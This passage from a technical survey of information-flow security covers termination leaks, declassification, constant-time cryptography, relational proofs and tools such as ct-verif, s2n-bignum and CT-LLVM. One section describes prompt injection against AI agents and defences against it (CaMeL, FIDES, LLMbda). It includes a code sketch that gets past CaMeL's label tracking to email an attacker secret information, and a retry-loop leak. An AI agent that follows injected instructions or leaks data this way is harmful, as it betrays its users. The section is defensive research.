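The theorem applies only if both runs finish. The rules therefore accept `while h != 0 do skip`, whose body assigns to nothing. This loop runs forever unless `h` is 0, so anyone who sees it finish learns that `h` is 0. The rules enforce termination-insensitive noninterference, which disregards leaks through whether a program finishes. The traditional excuse for disregarding these leaks was that they reveal at most one bit per run.

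In 2008 Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that the excuse fails once a program can produce output as it runs. Their program counts upwards in public and hangs when it reaches the secret:

```
for i = 0 to maxNat
    output i
    if i = secret then (while true do skip)
```

The last number the program outputs is the secret. Three of the best tools of the time, Jif for Java, FlowCaml for Caml and the SPARK Examiner for Ada, all accepted it. The outer loop may produce output because its condition is public, and the body of the `if` contains no output or assignment for the rules to forbid. The tools would reject a program that counted from 0 to `secret` and then hung, because its loop condition depends on the secret, even though it would behave identically.

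To measure the speed of the leak, Askarov and colleagues ran a FlowCaml version that stored each number in shared memory instead of printing it, while a second process watched for the numbers to stop. It leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds on a 3 GHz processor. They estimated that leaking a credit card number of roughly 50 bits would take about 18½ days. A 128-bit key would take too long to leak this way.

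They also proved that no accepted program can leak a secret much faster. At each step, the observer sees either the only possible output or silence, so t outputs allow at most t + 1 distinguishable outcomes, while an N-bit secret has 2ᴺ possible values. If all values are equally likely, watching the run improves the chance of guessing the secret by at most t/2ᴺ. This bound is reassuring for cryptographic keys but not for a four-digit PIN, which such a program could reveal with at most 10,000 outputs.

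Constant-time code largely avoids the problem because a type system for it requires every condition and memory address to be low. The type checker therefore rejects `if i = secret` immediately, and secrets can't determine how many times a loop runs.

### The password checker and declassification

Like the PIN check, a password checker has to reveal whether the guess was right, so strict noninterference forbids it. With `ok` as a low variable, the type checker rejects `ok := (guess = password)`. Languages such as Jif therefore let the programmer write

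```
ok := declassify(guess = password)
```

and treat the result as low. Without a limit on the number of guesses, an attacker can still try every password through this one approved release. The type checker has no say in that.

A cast of this kind invalidates the theorem as stated. Volpano and colleagues remarked that it seems quite difficult to say what the analysis still guarantees with such casts in the language. Much later work tried to answer that, and Sabelfeld and Sands sort the answers into four dimensions:

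- **What** the program releases. A policy might release only whether a number is even, or only four digits of a credit card number. Comparing only PIN checks that give the same answer is a policy of this kind.
- **Who** controls the release. If a policy permits any four digits per purchase, an attacker who chooses the digits can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number.
- **Where** the release happens, either in the code or between security levels. For example, secrets may have to pass through one designated component on their way to the public.
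- **When** it happens, such as only after payment, or only after more time than an attacker can afford.

A policy can be precise in one dimension and imprecise in another. Under one well-known "what" policy, declaring that `f(h)` may become public also permits the program to publish `h` whenever `f` is invertible, because `f(h)` then determines `h`. Sabelfeld and Sands warn that declaring an encrypted secret releasable is therefore risky, because the definition does not account for how hard decryption is.

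A type checker can check plain noninterference mechanically once it has a list of secrets. With declassification, a person must also decide which releases are legitimate, because a type checker cannot determine this. A program type-checks whether it contains `declassify(password)` or `declassify(guess = password)`.

### Languages that people have built

Jif extends Java with labels that name an owner and some readers. A value of type `int{Alice:Bob}` belongs to Alice, and Bob may read it too. Only code that holds Alice's authority may declassify it.

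Askarov and Sabelfeld tested Jif in 2005 by implementing a protocol for online poker without a trusted dealer. Their program was the largest written in a security-typed language at that point, and Smith puts it at about 4,500 lines. They wrote it in Java first, partly because Jif programs were often burdensome to debug, and then converted it to Jif. To do this, they had to write labelled signatures for the Java library classes, replace some classes with Jif versions, make classes generic over labels, label fields, methods and arguments, handle every possible runtime exception, and write helper functions to declassify large data structures. These steps had no fixed order, and they had to repeat them.

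Some of this work prevents leaks. A hand of cards in the poker program has two labels, one for the cards and one for the array that holds them. With a single label, a program could refer to the same array by a public name and a secret name, write a card through the secret name and read it through the public one. Other parts add assumptions that the check relies on, because a wrong signature for a library class can undermine it. Jif's threat model also excludes timing, caches and power consumption.

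In SPARK, a subset of Ada for high-integrity software, a programmer can attach a contract such as `Depends => (Ok => (Guess, Pin))` to a procedure. The contract states which inputs each output may depend on, and a tool checks the procedure's body against it. The contract doesn't label anything secret, but a reviewer can see straight away if the PIN affects an output that it shouldn't.

In cryptography, types usually enforce the constant-time rules rather than plain noninterference. HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic code that Firefox draws on, has a separate type for secret integers. Programs can add these integers or combine them bit by bit, but can't divide them, use them as array indices, or branch on an ordinary comparison of them, so the early-stopping PIN check wouldn't compile. Marking an integer as secret takes little more than a different type name.

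FaCT is a small language for writing constant-time code. Programmers can branch on secrets in the source, and the compiler turns those branches into branch-free selections or rejects the program if it can't do so safely. CT-Wasm adds secret integers to WebAssembly, the low-level format that web browsers run, so that a browser could check downloaded code before running it. A machine-checked proof shows that its type system is sound. Type checking the source doesn't cover what a later compiler does to the code, which is one reason for tools such as CT-LLVM that analyse code further down the compilation chain.

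Smith concluded that this kind of analysis had had little practical impact despite decades of research. He blamed the noninterference policy more than a lack of usable languages, since Jif and FlowCaml already existed. People want to publish census totals and encrypted messages, for example, but noninterference forbids both. It is hard to permit small leaks without also letting a malicious program exploit them. Screening downloaded software is harder still, because the analyst usually has no source code and can't trust the software's `declassify` statements. Constant-time cryptography is probably the most favourable case, because the programs are short and deliberately release secret information in few places, and their authors want the guarantee.

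### Labels for AI agents

The same rules protect integrity if "low" means trusted and "high" means untrusted. Noninterference then requires that changing untrusted input never changes anything trusted. This is useful for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read documents and call tools, such as those for sending email or making payments. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document the agent was only supposed to read, and the agent follows it.

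Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, label data by its source. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents a competing system, describes both. A privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text and can only return values. Labels on those values determine which tools may receive them. The systems track labels at run time, and in CaMeL the privileged model generates the code to be run, so there is no finished program to type-check in advance.

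Run-time tracking brings back the problem of the branch not taken. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch that actually runs, which allows a trick known since the 1970s. In outline:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes False and secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays True and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes False and no email goes out. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is above the threshold. The 1996 rules would reject this program. The third line forces `tmp` to be secret, and the fourth then forces `rich` to be secret, so the fifth sends a public message under a secret condition.

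CaMeL also ran inside an ordinary retry loop that it didn't track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so each attempt could leak one bit, and an attacker who could trigger repeated attempts could extract the whole secret. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but the theorem covers one fixed agent loop, and FIDES by design doesn't track secrets through control flow.

Garby and colleagues' system, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value has a label. The conversation with the model also has a label, which is at least as high as the label of every message sent in it. A program can fork or clear the conversation to keep untrusted text away from later decisions.

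Every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, including programs that request code from the model and run it. This means that changing data an observer may not see doesn't change the probabilities of what the observer does see, except through whether the program finishes. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, and the verified interpreter is the same software that calls the model.

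An agent would be of little use without exceptions to this rule. Suppose a user asks it to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The amount and account number come from an untrusted document, so a strict payment tool has to refuse them. LLMbda provides `endorse`, the integrity counterpart of `declassify`, which lets a program mark such a value as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value preserves the confidentiality guarantee. A person must still decide whether an invoice from this sender should be able to set the amount of a payment.

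Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with CaMeL's policy checks switched off. Switching them on halved CaMeL's score. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorems don't rule out such failures, since an agent can still do harm with a value its program has endorsed.

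## Evidence from machine-checked relational proofs

A relational proof can show that a program is secure even when a type checker rejects it, as with the assignment `l := h - h`. Relational Hoare logic provides rules for writing such proofs in steps small enough for a computer to check. This takes more work than type checking, since someone has to find the proof. The same rules can also be used to prove that code is constant-time, if the program keeps a log of its branches and memory addresses.

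### Two programs and two relations

Ordinary Hoare logic deals with one program at a time. It proves claims of the form "if condition P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards". In relational Hoare logic, P and Q are relations between two memories, and the claim is about two programs:

**C ~ C′ : P ⇒ Q**

This means that if C and C′ start from memories related by P, they end in memories related by Q. Noninterference is the case where C′ is C itself and P and Q are both "the public variables agree". Below, x₁ and x₂ are the values of `x` in the first and second runs.

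Benton (2004) named relational Hoare logic in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*. Benton mostly wanted to justify compiler optimisations, where the two programs being compared differ, but the same approach also captured a form of secure information flow. Naumann (2020), in *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic*, traces many of the rules to a little-known 1983 paper by Nissim Francez.

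Definitions differ on programs that don't finish. In Gaboardi and Stoughton's lecture slides, *Noninterference and Relational Hoare Logic*, the judgment requires that either both runs finish or neither does. Naumann mostly uses a termination-insensitive version, which constrains only pairs of runs that both finish.

The basic rules run both programs in step:

- **Assignment.** To prove Q after both runs execute `x := e`, replace x₁ in Q by e₁ and x₂ by e₂, and prove the result beforehand. For `l := h - h`, Q is l₁ = l₂, which becomes h₁ − h₁ = h₂ − h₂. Both sides are zero, so the proof is finished.
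- **Sequence.** To get from P to Q through two commands, find a relation that holds between them, and prove each half.
- **Conditional.** If P guarantees that the two conditions have the same truth value, prove Q for the two "then" branches together and for the two "else" branches together.
- **Loop.** Find an invariant relation J that guarantees that the two loop conditions agree, and show that one round in each run preserves J. Then J still holds when the loops end.

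### A proof for a selection routine

The following routine copies one of two n-word arrays, `x` or `y`, into `out`. A secret bit `b` determines which one.

```
mask = 0 - b;
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    out[i] = (x[i] & mask) | (y[i] & ~mask);
    i = i + 1;
}
```

If `b` is 1, `mask` is all ones and each round copies a word of `x`. If `b` is 0, `mask` is zero and each round copies a word of `y`. The contents of the arrays are also secret, but `n` and the addresses of the arrays are public. Suppose the observer sees the outcome of every loop test and every array address that the routine reads or writes, and that the program appends all of these to a variable `log`. Suppose also that the arrays don't overlap each other or the memory that holds the program's other variables.

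We want to prove that if the public inputs and the logs agree at the start, the logs agree at the end. Let J be the relation "i₁ = i₂, n₁ = n₂, the array addresses agree, and log₁ = log₂".

1. The command `mask = 0 - b` may produce different masks in the two runs. That is harmless, because J puts no condition on `mask`. After `i = 0`, J holds.
2. Since i₁ = i₂ and n₁ = n₂, the loop tests have the same outcome. Both runs append the same entry to their logs, and the loop rule applies.
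3. In each round, both runs read `x[i]` and `y[i]` and write `out[i]`. By J, these are the same three addresses in both runs, so the logs still agree. The words stored may differ, but J puts no condition on the contents of the arrays either.
4. Adding 1 to `i` in both runs keeps i₁ = i₂. The round has preserved J, so J holds when the loops end, and the logs agree.

If the programmer had written `if (b) out[i] = x[i]; else out[i] = y[i];` instead, the proof would have failed at the condition, because it would have needed b₁ = b₂, which nothing guarantees for a secret.

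The proof does not depend on what the routine computes. The same proof would work if the programmer had swapped `x` and `y` by mistake, so it is no evidence that the routine copies the right array. The proof needs the assumption about overlap because, if `out` overlapped the memory holding `n`, the routine could overwrite `n` with secret data, and the two loops might then stop at different times.

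### When the runs take different branches

If the observer sees only final public values, two runs may safely take different branches. Gaboardi and Stoughton give the example `if x mod 3 = 0 then y := 1 else y := 1`, with `x` secret and `y` public. The in-step rule for conditionals doesn't apply, because the two runs may have different values of `x`. A more general rule covers all four combinations of branches, and both runs set `y` to 1 in each. One-sided rules also let one run execute a command while the other waits.

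Loops are harder to line up. Naumann compares two programs that compute a factorial. Both start with `y` equal to the input and `z` equal to 1, and the slower one also starts with `w` equal to 0:

```
while y != 0 do                 while y != 0 do
    z := z * y;                     if w mod 2 = 0 then
    y := y - 1                          z := z * y; y := y - 1;
                                    w := w + 1
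```

The program on the right does nothing useful in every other round. If both programs advance one round at a time, their values of `y` and `z` soon differ, and there is no simple invariant. If the program on the right takes two rounds for each round on the left, the invariant is that `y` and `z` agree, and the proof doesn't have to involve factorials. A general loop rule lets the user specify when only the left run moves, when only the right run moves, and when both do. The rule requires these cases to cover every pair of runs.

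Two programs can always be aligned by running one to the end and then the other, as in self-composition. Nagasamudram, Banerjee and Naumann (2025) point out in *Alignment Complete Relational Hoare Logics for Some and All* that a complete ordinary Hoare logic plus this crude alignment is a complete relational logic for properties of all pairs of runs. The other rules can therefore make proofs shorter but don't make more judgments provable, and it isn't well understood when they shorten proofs. Francez asked in 1983 for a formal account of when the relational method simplifies a proof, and Naumann listed the problem as still open in 2020.

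### Product programs and ct-verif

Instead of using special rules, one can build a single program that carries out both runs and hand it to an ordinary verifier. This is called a product program. Self-composition produces one kind of product, and running both copies in step produces another. A tool called ct-verif, which Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, built for C code, constructs the in-step kind automatically. For the selection routine, the product looks roughly like this, with a prime marking the second run:

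```
assume n == n' and the array addresses agree;
mask = 0 - b;                  mask' = 0 - b';
i = 0;                         i' = 0;
assert (i < n) == (i' < n');
while (i < n) {
    assert address of x[i] == address of x'[i'];   (same for y, out)
    out[i] = ...;              out'[i'] = ...;
    i = i + 1;                 i' = i' + 1;
    assert (i < n) == (i' < n');
}
```

An assertion is a claim that must hold whenever the program reaches it. The product needs only one loop because two runs of constant-time code with the same public inputs must take the same branches, and an assertion fails if the branches would differ. Almeida and colleagues proved that a program without errors of its own is constant-time exactly when no assertion in its product can fail. A failing assertion therefore always corresponds to a real leak under the leakage model, and if none can fail, the program is constant-time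 for all inputs.

The Coq proof assistant checked this theorem for a small teaching language. The ct-verif tool itself works on LLVM code, the intermediate form that the Clang compiler produces from C, and depends on a translator, the Boogie program verifier and an automatic solver. The Coq proof doesn't cover any of these, so a positive result from ct-verif relies on more unverified software than a proof written in a proof assistant does.

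In return, ct-verif needs very little human help. The user marks the public inputs, and the tool works out the loop invariants, which are usually equalities between variables and their copies, like those in J. It verified OpenSSL's code for decrypting TLS records, the units of encrypted web traffic, in about 30 seconds, including the time to build the product. An implementation of the elliptic curve Curve25519 took nearly eight minutes. One loop in a fixed-point arithmetic library needed a handwritten invariant.

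The OpenSSL result excludes two routines written in assembly, the SHA-1 compression function and AES-128 encryption. It shows only that any leak must come from one of those two. Almeida and colleagues note that OpenSSL's AES-128 did read memory at secret-dependent addresses, so the decryption code as a whole was not constant-time, although ct-verif's result for the surrounding code was correct.

Some code breaks the constant-time rules deliberately. A decryption function in the NaCl library first checks whether a message is authentic, and returns early if it isn't. That branch depends on the secret key, but the caller learns the result of the check anyway. ct-verif handles such cases with a second kind of product. At branches that the programmer has marked as benign, the two copies run separately and each keeps its own log. At the end, the product assumes that the public outputs agree, then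 asserts that the logs agree. Marking the wrong branch as benign can't make an insecure program pass, because the product still compares the logs. An insecure program can pass if the programmer declares the wrong output public, because the tool then ignores every pair of runs in which that output differs.

The compiler transforms the code further after the stage that ct-verif checks. Almeida and colleagues argue that the remaining steps generally preserve branches and memory addresses, but not the sizes of the operands that reach variable-time instructions. Proving theorems about the machine code avoids relying on that argument.

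### s2n-bignum

Amazon's s2n-bignum library provides large-integer arithmetic for elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA. Its developers write the routines directly in assembly for Arm and x86 processors, and AWS-LC, Amazon's general cryptographic library, uses many of them. By 2025 the developers had used the HOL Light proof assistant to prove 1,013 correctness properties of 615 routines, in about 860,000 lines of proof. Amazon Web Services (2024) estimated that implementing and integrating two widely used algorithms, X25519 and Ed25519, with these proofs took about one person-year.

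For most of the library's history, those theorems covered only the results that routines compute. The README of AWS Labs' *s2n-bignum* describes a machine-checked proof that each function's mathematical result is correct. It also says that each function is written in a constant-time "style", but this was a coding discipline that no theorem backed up.

Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, presented a logic in which it could be proved. The rules above depend on structured programs, but machine code has jumps instead of loops, and the program is itself stored as bytes in memory, which it could overwrite. The precondition in their judgment therefore states which bytes are in memory and where the processor starts, and the judgment doesn't name any programs.

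The judgment also fixes the number of instructions that each run executes. Without this, users could not soundly combine two proved postconditions into one, as a logic should allow. For example, suppose a loop adds 1 to a register until the register reaches 3. The run eventually reaches the comparison with 2 in the register, and it eventually reaches the comparison with 3 there. Combining these postconditions would give the false conclusion that the register eventually contains 2 and 3 at once. Fixing the number of steps prevents this because the register has only one value after any given number of steps.

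Mazzucato and colleagues express constant time by adding a list of events to the machine state. Every load and store appends its address and size, and every branch appends its source and destination. They then give two equivalent definitions of constant time.

The relational property requires that two runs starting with the same public data and the same event list end with event lists identical to each other.

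The other definition involves one run at a time. A program is constant-time if there is a function f such that every run with public data p appends exactly f(p) to the list. For the selection routine, writing x, y and out for the addresses of the arrays, f gives

```
true, x, y, out, true, x+1, y+1, out+1, ..., false
```

with n groups of four entries before the final `false`. The secrets don't appear anywhere in it.

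The two definitions agree for a deterministic program. If f exists, two runs with the same public data p both append f(p), so their lists match. Conversely, if all runs with the same public data p append the same events, we can define f(p) as those events.

This is consistent with the theorem that noninterference is not a trace property. Once f is fixed, a single run can violate the requirement by appending something else. But the definition only requires that some f fits all the runs, and for any single run there is always an f that fits it. Requiring the same f for every secret implicitly compares pairs of runs.

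The one-run definition is convenient because its proof has nearly the same structure as a proof of correctness, and one proof can establish both. The cost is that someone has to write f down. These are the sizes that Mazzucato and colleagues report for two routines:

| Routine | Instructions | Correctness alone | Correctness and constant time together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `bignum_copy`, which copies a large integer | 16 | 180 lines | 277 lines |
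| `bignum_inv_p25519`, which computes a modular inverse | 1,033 | 2,303 lines | 2,633 lines |

Proving constant time adds 14% to the long routine's proof, and most of the addition is f, which contains 90 memory events. Once f was in place, extending the correctness proof was easy. By contrast, the separate two-run proof for `bignum_copy` needed no f but took 276 lines on top of the 180. Proving constant time seems to take little extra work once there is a correctness proof, but the correctness proof is the laborious part, and the evidence covers only two routines.

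They used the same logic to prove that fast versions of 15 routines compute the same results as slower versions that are easier to verify. This equivalence doesn't imply that if one version is constant-time, the other is too. For instance, one of their worked examples presents an equivalence between two comparison loops that differ in the same way as the leaky and repaired PIN checks.

Since late 2025, according to the soundness document of s2n-bignum, the library has included constant-time proofs alongside the correctness proofs. The model records events for instructions whose duration may depend on data, such as integer division. For each covered function, the theorem establishes that

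- the sequence of instructions executed and all memory addresses accessed are independent of the secret inputs, and
- no instruction with potentially data-dependent timing executes.

The proofs cover every function that AWS-LC currently uses, on Arm and x86. These include routines for arithmetic on the P-256, P-384 and P-521 curves, X25519, Ed25519 and ML-KEM, a newer algorithm designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The rest of the library still relies on coding discipline and timing tests, though the developers plan to extend the proofs to all of it. One function is deliberately not constant-time and is named `mlkem_rej_uniform_VARIABLE_TIME` to warn callers.

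The same proofs show that the functions access memory only within their declared bounds. The correctness theorems don't guarantee this, because every address is readable in the model, so the theorems can still hold if a function makes a stray read that doesn't affect its result. `mlkem_rej_uniform_VARIABLE_TIME` doesn't have a memory-safety proof yet, because the developers prove memory safety and constant time together, and this function can't be proved constant-time.

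Much of the s2n-bignum document is a list of what could be wrong even though the proofs are right. Several of its points bear on timing:

- **Hardware.** The theorem is about which instructions run, not how long they take. Newer Arm chips and Intel chips offer modes that guarantee data-independent timing for a listed set of instructions, but AMD has no equivalent. Power consumption and changes in clock frequency can still reveal something in those modes.
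- **Speculative execution.** The model includes only instructions that the program really executes, and not those that the processor starts on a guess and then abandons.
- **Reassembly.** The proofs are about particular bytes, which the build compares with its own output. If another project takes the assembly source and assembles it elsewhere, nothing systematically checks that the bytes are the same.
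- **The processor model.** People wrote it by hand from the manufacturers' manuals. An automatic test runs random instructions through the model and on real processors and compares the results, for 30 minutes on eight cores each time. It compares register and memory values, so it wouldn't notice if someone had wrongly classed an instruction as having fixed duration.

Errors in the logical machinery are probably the smallest concern. Every HOL Light theorem has to pass through a kernel of about 400 lines, in which nobody has found a soundness bug since 2003. A mistake elsewhere in the proof software can make a proof fail, but it can't produce a false theorem.

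The library's guarantees also depend on its callers. Some functions assume that their inputs are already reduced or that their buffers don't overlap, and no proof shows that every call meets these assumptions. mlkem-native, an implementation of ML-KEM, publishes a similar document about its own proofs. The project combines HOL Light theorems about assembly with automatic checks of C code, and people compared the two sets of statements by hand.

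### Proofs that pass through a compiler

Writing assembly by hand takes a lot of work. The alternative is to prove that the source code is constant-time and that the compiler keeps it constant-time. One sufficient condition for the compiler is that the log of the compiled program can be computed from the log of the source program and public data. Two runs with the same public data and equal source logs then have equal compiled logs. The compiler that turned a branch-free selection into a conditional jump fails this condition, because the outcome of the jump depends on a secret that does not appear in the source log.

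Jasmin, the language for cryptographic code mentioned earlier, uses this approach. Its tools can translate a program into the language of EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and add a variable that records branch conditions and memory addresses. A person then proves that this variable has the same value in any two runs with the same public inputs. EasyCrypt suits this work because, as Gaboardi and Stoughton describe, it has a built-in relational Hoare logic that also handles programs that make random choices. A separate Coq proof shows that the Jasmin compiler preserves constant time, so the result proved for the source also holds for the assembly.

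In 2025 Conoly and colleagues obtained a similar result for Bedrock2, a small C-like language whose compiler produces RISC-V machine code. They had to handle nondeterminism in the source language, which doesn't fix, for example, where in memory a temporary buffer goes. The buffer's address can therefore differ between runs with the same public inputs, which must be allowed as long as the address doesn't depend on a secret. As in the one-run definition for s2n-bignum, they require a single run's log to be a function of permitted information, which here includes these nondeterministic choices as well as the public inputs. For several core cryptographic routines, they combined the proofs about the programs and the compiler into one Coq theorem about the machine code.

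These projects let programmers work in a more comfortable language than s2n-bignum does, but the guarantee applies only to code that goes through the verified compiler. Most cryptographic C code goes through GCC or Clang, neither of which has such a proof.

### Proofs that leave timing out

A very thorough proof about software can leave out timing entirely. The best-known example in information flow is the proof for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2013 Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for its 8,830 lines of C. The kernel can divide the machine into partitions, with a policy that states which partitions may send information to which others. If the system is suitably configured, what a partition can observe through the kernel depends only on the partitions that the policy allows to influence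 it.

They proved this for an abstract specification of the kernel and carried it down to the C code by refinement. For refinement to preserve noninterference, they first had to remove choices that the specification left open. The proof assumes that the compiler and the hardware are correct, and it excludes timing channels. The model of the kernel contains no clock or cache, so the theorem still holds even if one partition can learn something by timing an operation or probing the cache.

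Apple's recent proofs are about correctness instead. On May 22, 2026, Apple released new source code for corecrypto, the cryptographic library in its operating systems, with proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. The proofs take more than 50,000 steps in the proof assistant Isabelle and show that the C code implements the published standards. Further proofs show that hand-written Arm assembly routines are equivalent to the C routines they replace. While working on the proofs, the team found a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could have silently produced wrong results in rare cases.

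All of this work concerns functional correctness. Apple says it writes the code to avoid timing leaks and turns on the processor's data-independent timing mode, but it relies on conventional testing and simulation tools to check for leakage. The equivalence proofs for the assembly routines don't rule out leaks, just as an equivalence proof for the two comparison loops above wouldn't. The proofs also assume that the compiler is correct.

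Microsoft has split the work on its SymCrypt library in the same way. In 2025 it announced that it was rewriting the library in Rust and proving functional correctness in Lean, while a separate testing tool would look for timing leaks in the compiled code. A "formally verified" cryptographic library has therefore often been proved only to compute the right answers, and one has to read the theorem to find out whether the proof also covers timing.

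### One program under two leakage models

Even a theorem about timing depends on what its authors put in the log. Almeida and colleagues show this with a function that copies part of an array, beginning at a secret position. The obvious version tests at each index whether it lies within the wanted range, and so leaks the position through its branches. A second version replaces the test with arithmetic on a mask:

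```
for (i = 0, j = 0; i < len; i++) {
    in_range = ...;                  (all ones if i is in range, else 0)
    out[j] = out[j] | (in[i] & in_range);
    j = j + (in_range % 2);
}
```

The only branch now depends on `len`, which is public. If the log contains only branches, this version is secure, and a proof assistant would accept a proof of that for every array and starting position. Such a proof would also rule out a branch that only one secret value triggers, which random testing is likely to miss.

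The function still leaks the secret position. The index `j` stays at 0 until the loop reaches the start of the wanted range, then begins to rise. An observer who can follow the addresses written in `out`, for instance through the cache, can see when that happens. If the log includes addresses, the proof fails at the write to `out[j]`, because `j` may differ between the two runs.

The remainder operation may be a third leak on processors where division time varies. A log of branches and addresses doesn't show that leak either. The version that Almeida and colleagues finally recommend avoids all three leaks by going through every position of `out` for every position of `in`. For an array of 1,000 bytes and a copy of 100, the main loop takes 100,000 steps instead of 1,000. Whether the extra work is necessary depends on the processor and on what the attacker can measure, and a proof assistant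 can't determine either.

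## Evidence from automatic analysis of whole libraries and compiled code

OpenSSL contains more than 14,000 functions, so writing a relational proof for each is impractical. The ct-verif tool requires less manual work, but a person must still choose the function and mark its public inputs. People can overlook vulnerable code when they choose. Zhang and Barthe's *CT-LLVM* gives the example of Base64 decoding, which libraries use to convert stored private keys from text to binary. Most libraries do this by looking up each secret character in a table. Cryptographers rarely look at this code, and nobody ran a constant-time tool on it until 2021. A tool that covers a whole library without manual labels would have found these secret-dependent lookups earlier.

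### Why taint tracking can ignore implicit flows

Static taint analysis examines a program's code without running it. It marks the secret inputs and everything computed from them as tainted, then reports every branch, memory address and variable-time instruction that uses a tainted value.

The type systems above needed a program-counter label to catch implicit flows. A constant-time analysis can do without one. Take this code:

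```
if (secret) x = 1; else x = 0;
y = table[x];
```

No data moves from `secret` to `x`, so a tool that follows only data leaves `x` untainted and misses the leaky table lookup. But the tool has already rejected the program because its first line branches on `secret`. If the programmer replaces the branch with `x = (secret != 0)`, data does flow from `secret` to `x`, and the tool reports the lookup.

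If the tool reports nothing, every branch condition is untainted, so two runs with the same public inputs always take the same branches. This rules out implicit flows, which can arise only when the runs take different branches.

The argument fails if the tool misses a single data dependency, and dependencies that pass through memory are easy to miss.

### How CT-LLVM works

CT-LLVM is a plug-in for LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. It examines LLVM's intermediate code and gets most of its information from analyses that the compiler already performs for optimisation.

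CT-LLVM uses a form of intermediate code that assigns each variable only once, and LLVM keeps a list of the instructions that use each variable. Following these lists from a secret finds everything the program computes from it, as long as the values stay in variables. Zhang and Barthe tried this on six known leaks in AES, RSA, ECDSA and Kyber. It was enough to find all six, and took less than 50 lines of code.

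The lists don't show where a secret goes when a program stores it in memory and loads it again later. For these cases, CT-LLVM uses LLVM's alias analysis, which checks whether two addresses can refer to the same place. The answer can be yes, no, partly or maybe. To be sound, CT-LLVM has to treat "maybe" as "yes", which produces false positives. For one ECDSA implementation, it reported 7 true violations and no false ones when it ignored the "maybe" answers, compared with 56 true and 42 false when it included them. CT-LLVM avoids some false positives by ignoring any load that can't happen after the store.

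CT-LLVM also treats a pointer to a key as public and whatever the program loads from that address as secret. It does this because code that receives such a pointer usually checks first that it isn't null, and the check reveals nothing about the key. Two earlier tools, FlowTracker and CtChecker, raise an alarm at the null check.

CT-LLVM can treat every function argument as secret, so nobody has to label the secrets. A function that passes is constant-time whichever arguments are really secret. If a function fails, the tool reports the argument and the line, and a person decides whether that argument ever holds a secret.

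The tool has two modes:

- **Proof mode** copies the code of every called function into its caller, so that it can follow all the data. It refuses a function if this is impossible, for example because the function is recursive, contains assembly code or calls something whose code isn't available.
- **Violation-finding mode** accepts such functions by assuming that the missing code is constant-time and writes no secrets to memory. It can find leaks but can't prove that there are none.

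### Kyber512 and nine libraries

Zhang and Barthe ran proof mode on an implementation of Kyber512, one version of the algorithm that became ML-KEM. The tool analysed 45,316 lines of intermediate code in 5.5 seconds and proved 30 of 41 functions constant-time, with every argument treated as secret. It rejected the other eleven for four reasons:

- Four functions contain a `select` instruction, which picks one of two values according to a secret condition. The compiler may later turn `select` into a branch, although Zhang and Barthe couldn't get it to do so here.
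- One function compares two arrays and so reveals their length. This matters only if the length is secret.
- Five functions use rejection sampling, which draws a random number and draws again if the number is out of range.
- One function is a plain false positive. It keeps a public byte count in the same array as secret data, and the alias analysis couldn't rule out that a secret would overwrite the count.

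Rejection sampling violates the usual definition of constant time because the number of draws depends on the random numbers. Zhang and Barthe point out that it satisfies a probabilistic version of the definition. Kyber's rejection sampling can also be defended more simply, because its random numbers come from a seed in the public key, so anyone can repeat the sampling and count the draws. The tool rejects these functions because it treats everything, including the seed, as secret.

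None of the eleven rejections is therefore a confirmed leak. The 41 functions include most of the building blocks of Kyber512, but not the full decapsulation function, which uses the private key to recover a shared secret. The decryption routine inside that function passed.

The same method, with limits on function size, gave these results for nine libraries:

| Library | Functions | Analysable in proof mode | Proved, as a share of analysable | Seconds |
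| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSSL | 14,351 | 32% | 77% | 290 |
| Tongsuo | 12,576 | 32% | 77% | 220 |
| BoringSSL | 5,624 | 29% | 72% | 37 |
| Libgcrypt | 2,716 | 35% | 62% | 52 |
| s2n-tls | 1,911 | 17% | 81% | 14 |
| wolfSSL | 1,802 | 42% | 41% | 38 |
| GmSSL | 1,550 | 33% | 28% | 87 |
| Mbed TLS | 1,548 | 33% | 45% | 23 |
| BearSSL | 1,268 | 70% | 69% | 145 |

On average, the tool could analyse 36% of a library's functions and proved 61% of those, or about 22% of all functions. Analysing all nine libraries took about 15 minutes.

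Only 1.5% of the unanalysable functions exceeded the size limits, so more computing time would hardly help. Indirect branches, such as calls through function pointers, account for 48%, and calls to functions defined elsewhere for another 43%. BearSSL does well because it has few of either. Small functions that call nothing are the easiest to analyse, while a function that chooses between several ciphers at run time probably does so through a pointer. The 22% may therefore include a lot of simple helper code.

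Not all the rejected functions leak, since many will have failed only because the tool treated a public argument as secret. Zhang and Barthe describe only some violations that they confirmed by hand, so the overall false-positive rate is unknown. These include a table lookup in s2n-tls's Base64 code, which the developers have fixed, and a division that leaks secrets in GmSSL's version of Kyber.

### More precise methods

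Taint analysis, like type checking, rejects harmless code such as a branch on `h - h`, where `h` is secret. Self-composition accepts such code but is much slower. Cai, Song and Chen (2024), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations*, combine the two in a tool called CT-Prover, which uses the expensive method only where the cheap one fails:

1. A fast taint analysis clears most branches and addresses. It doesn't distinguish between the elements of an array.
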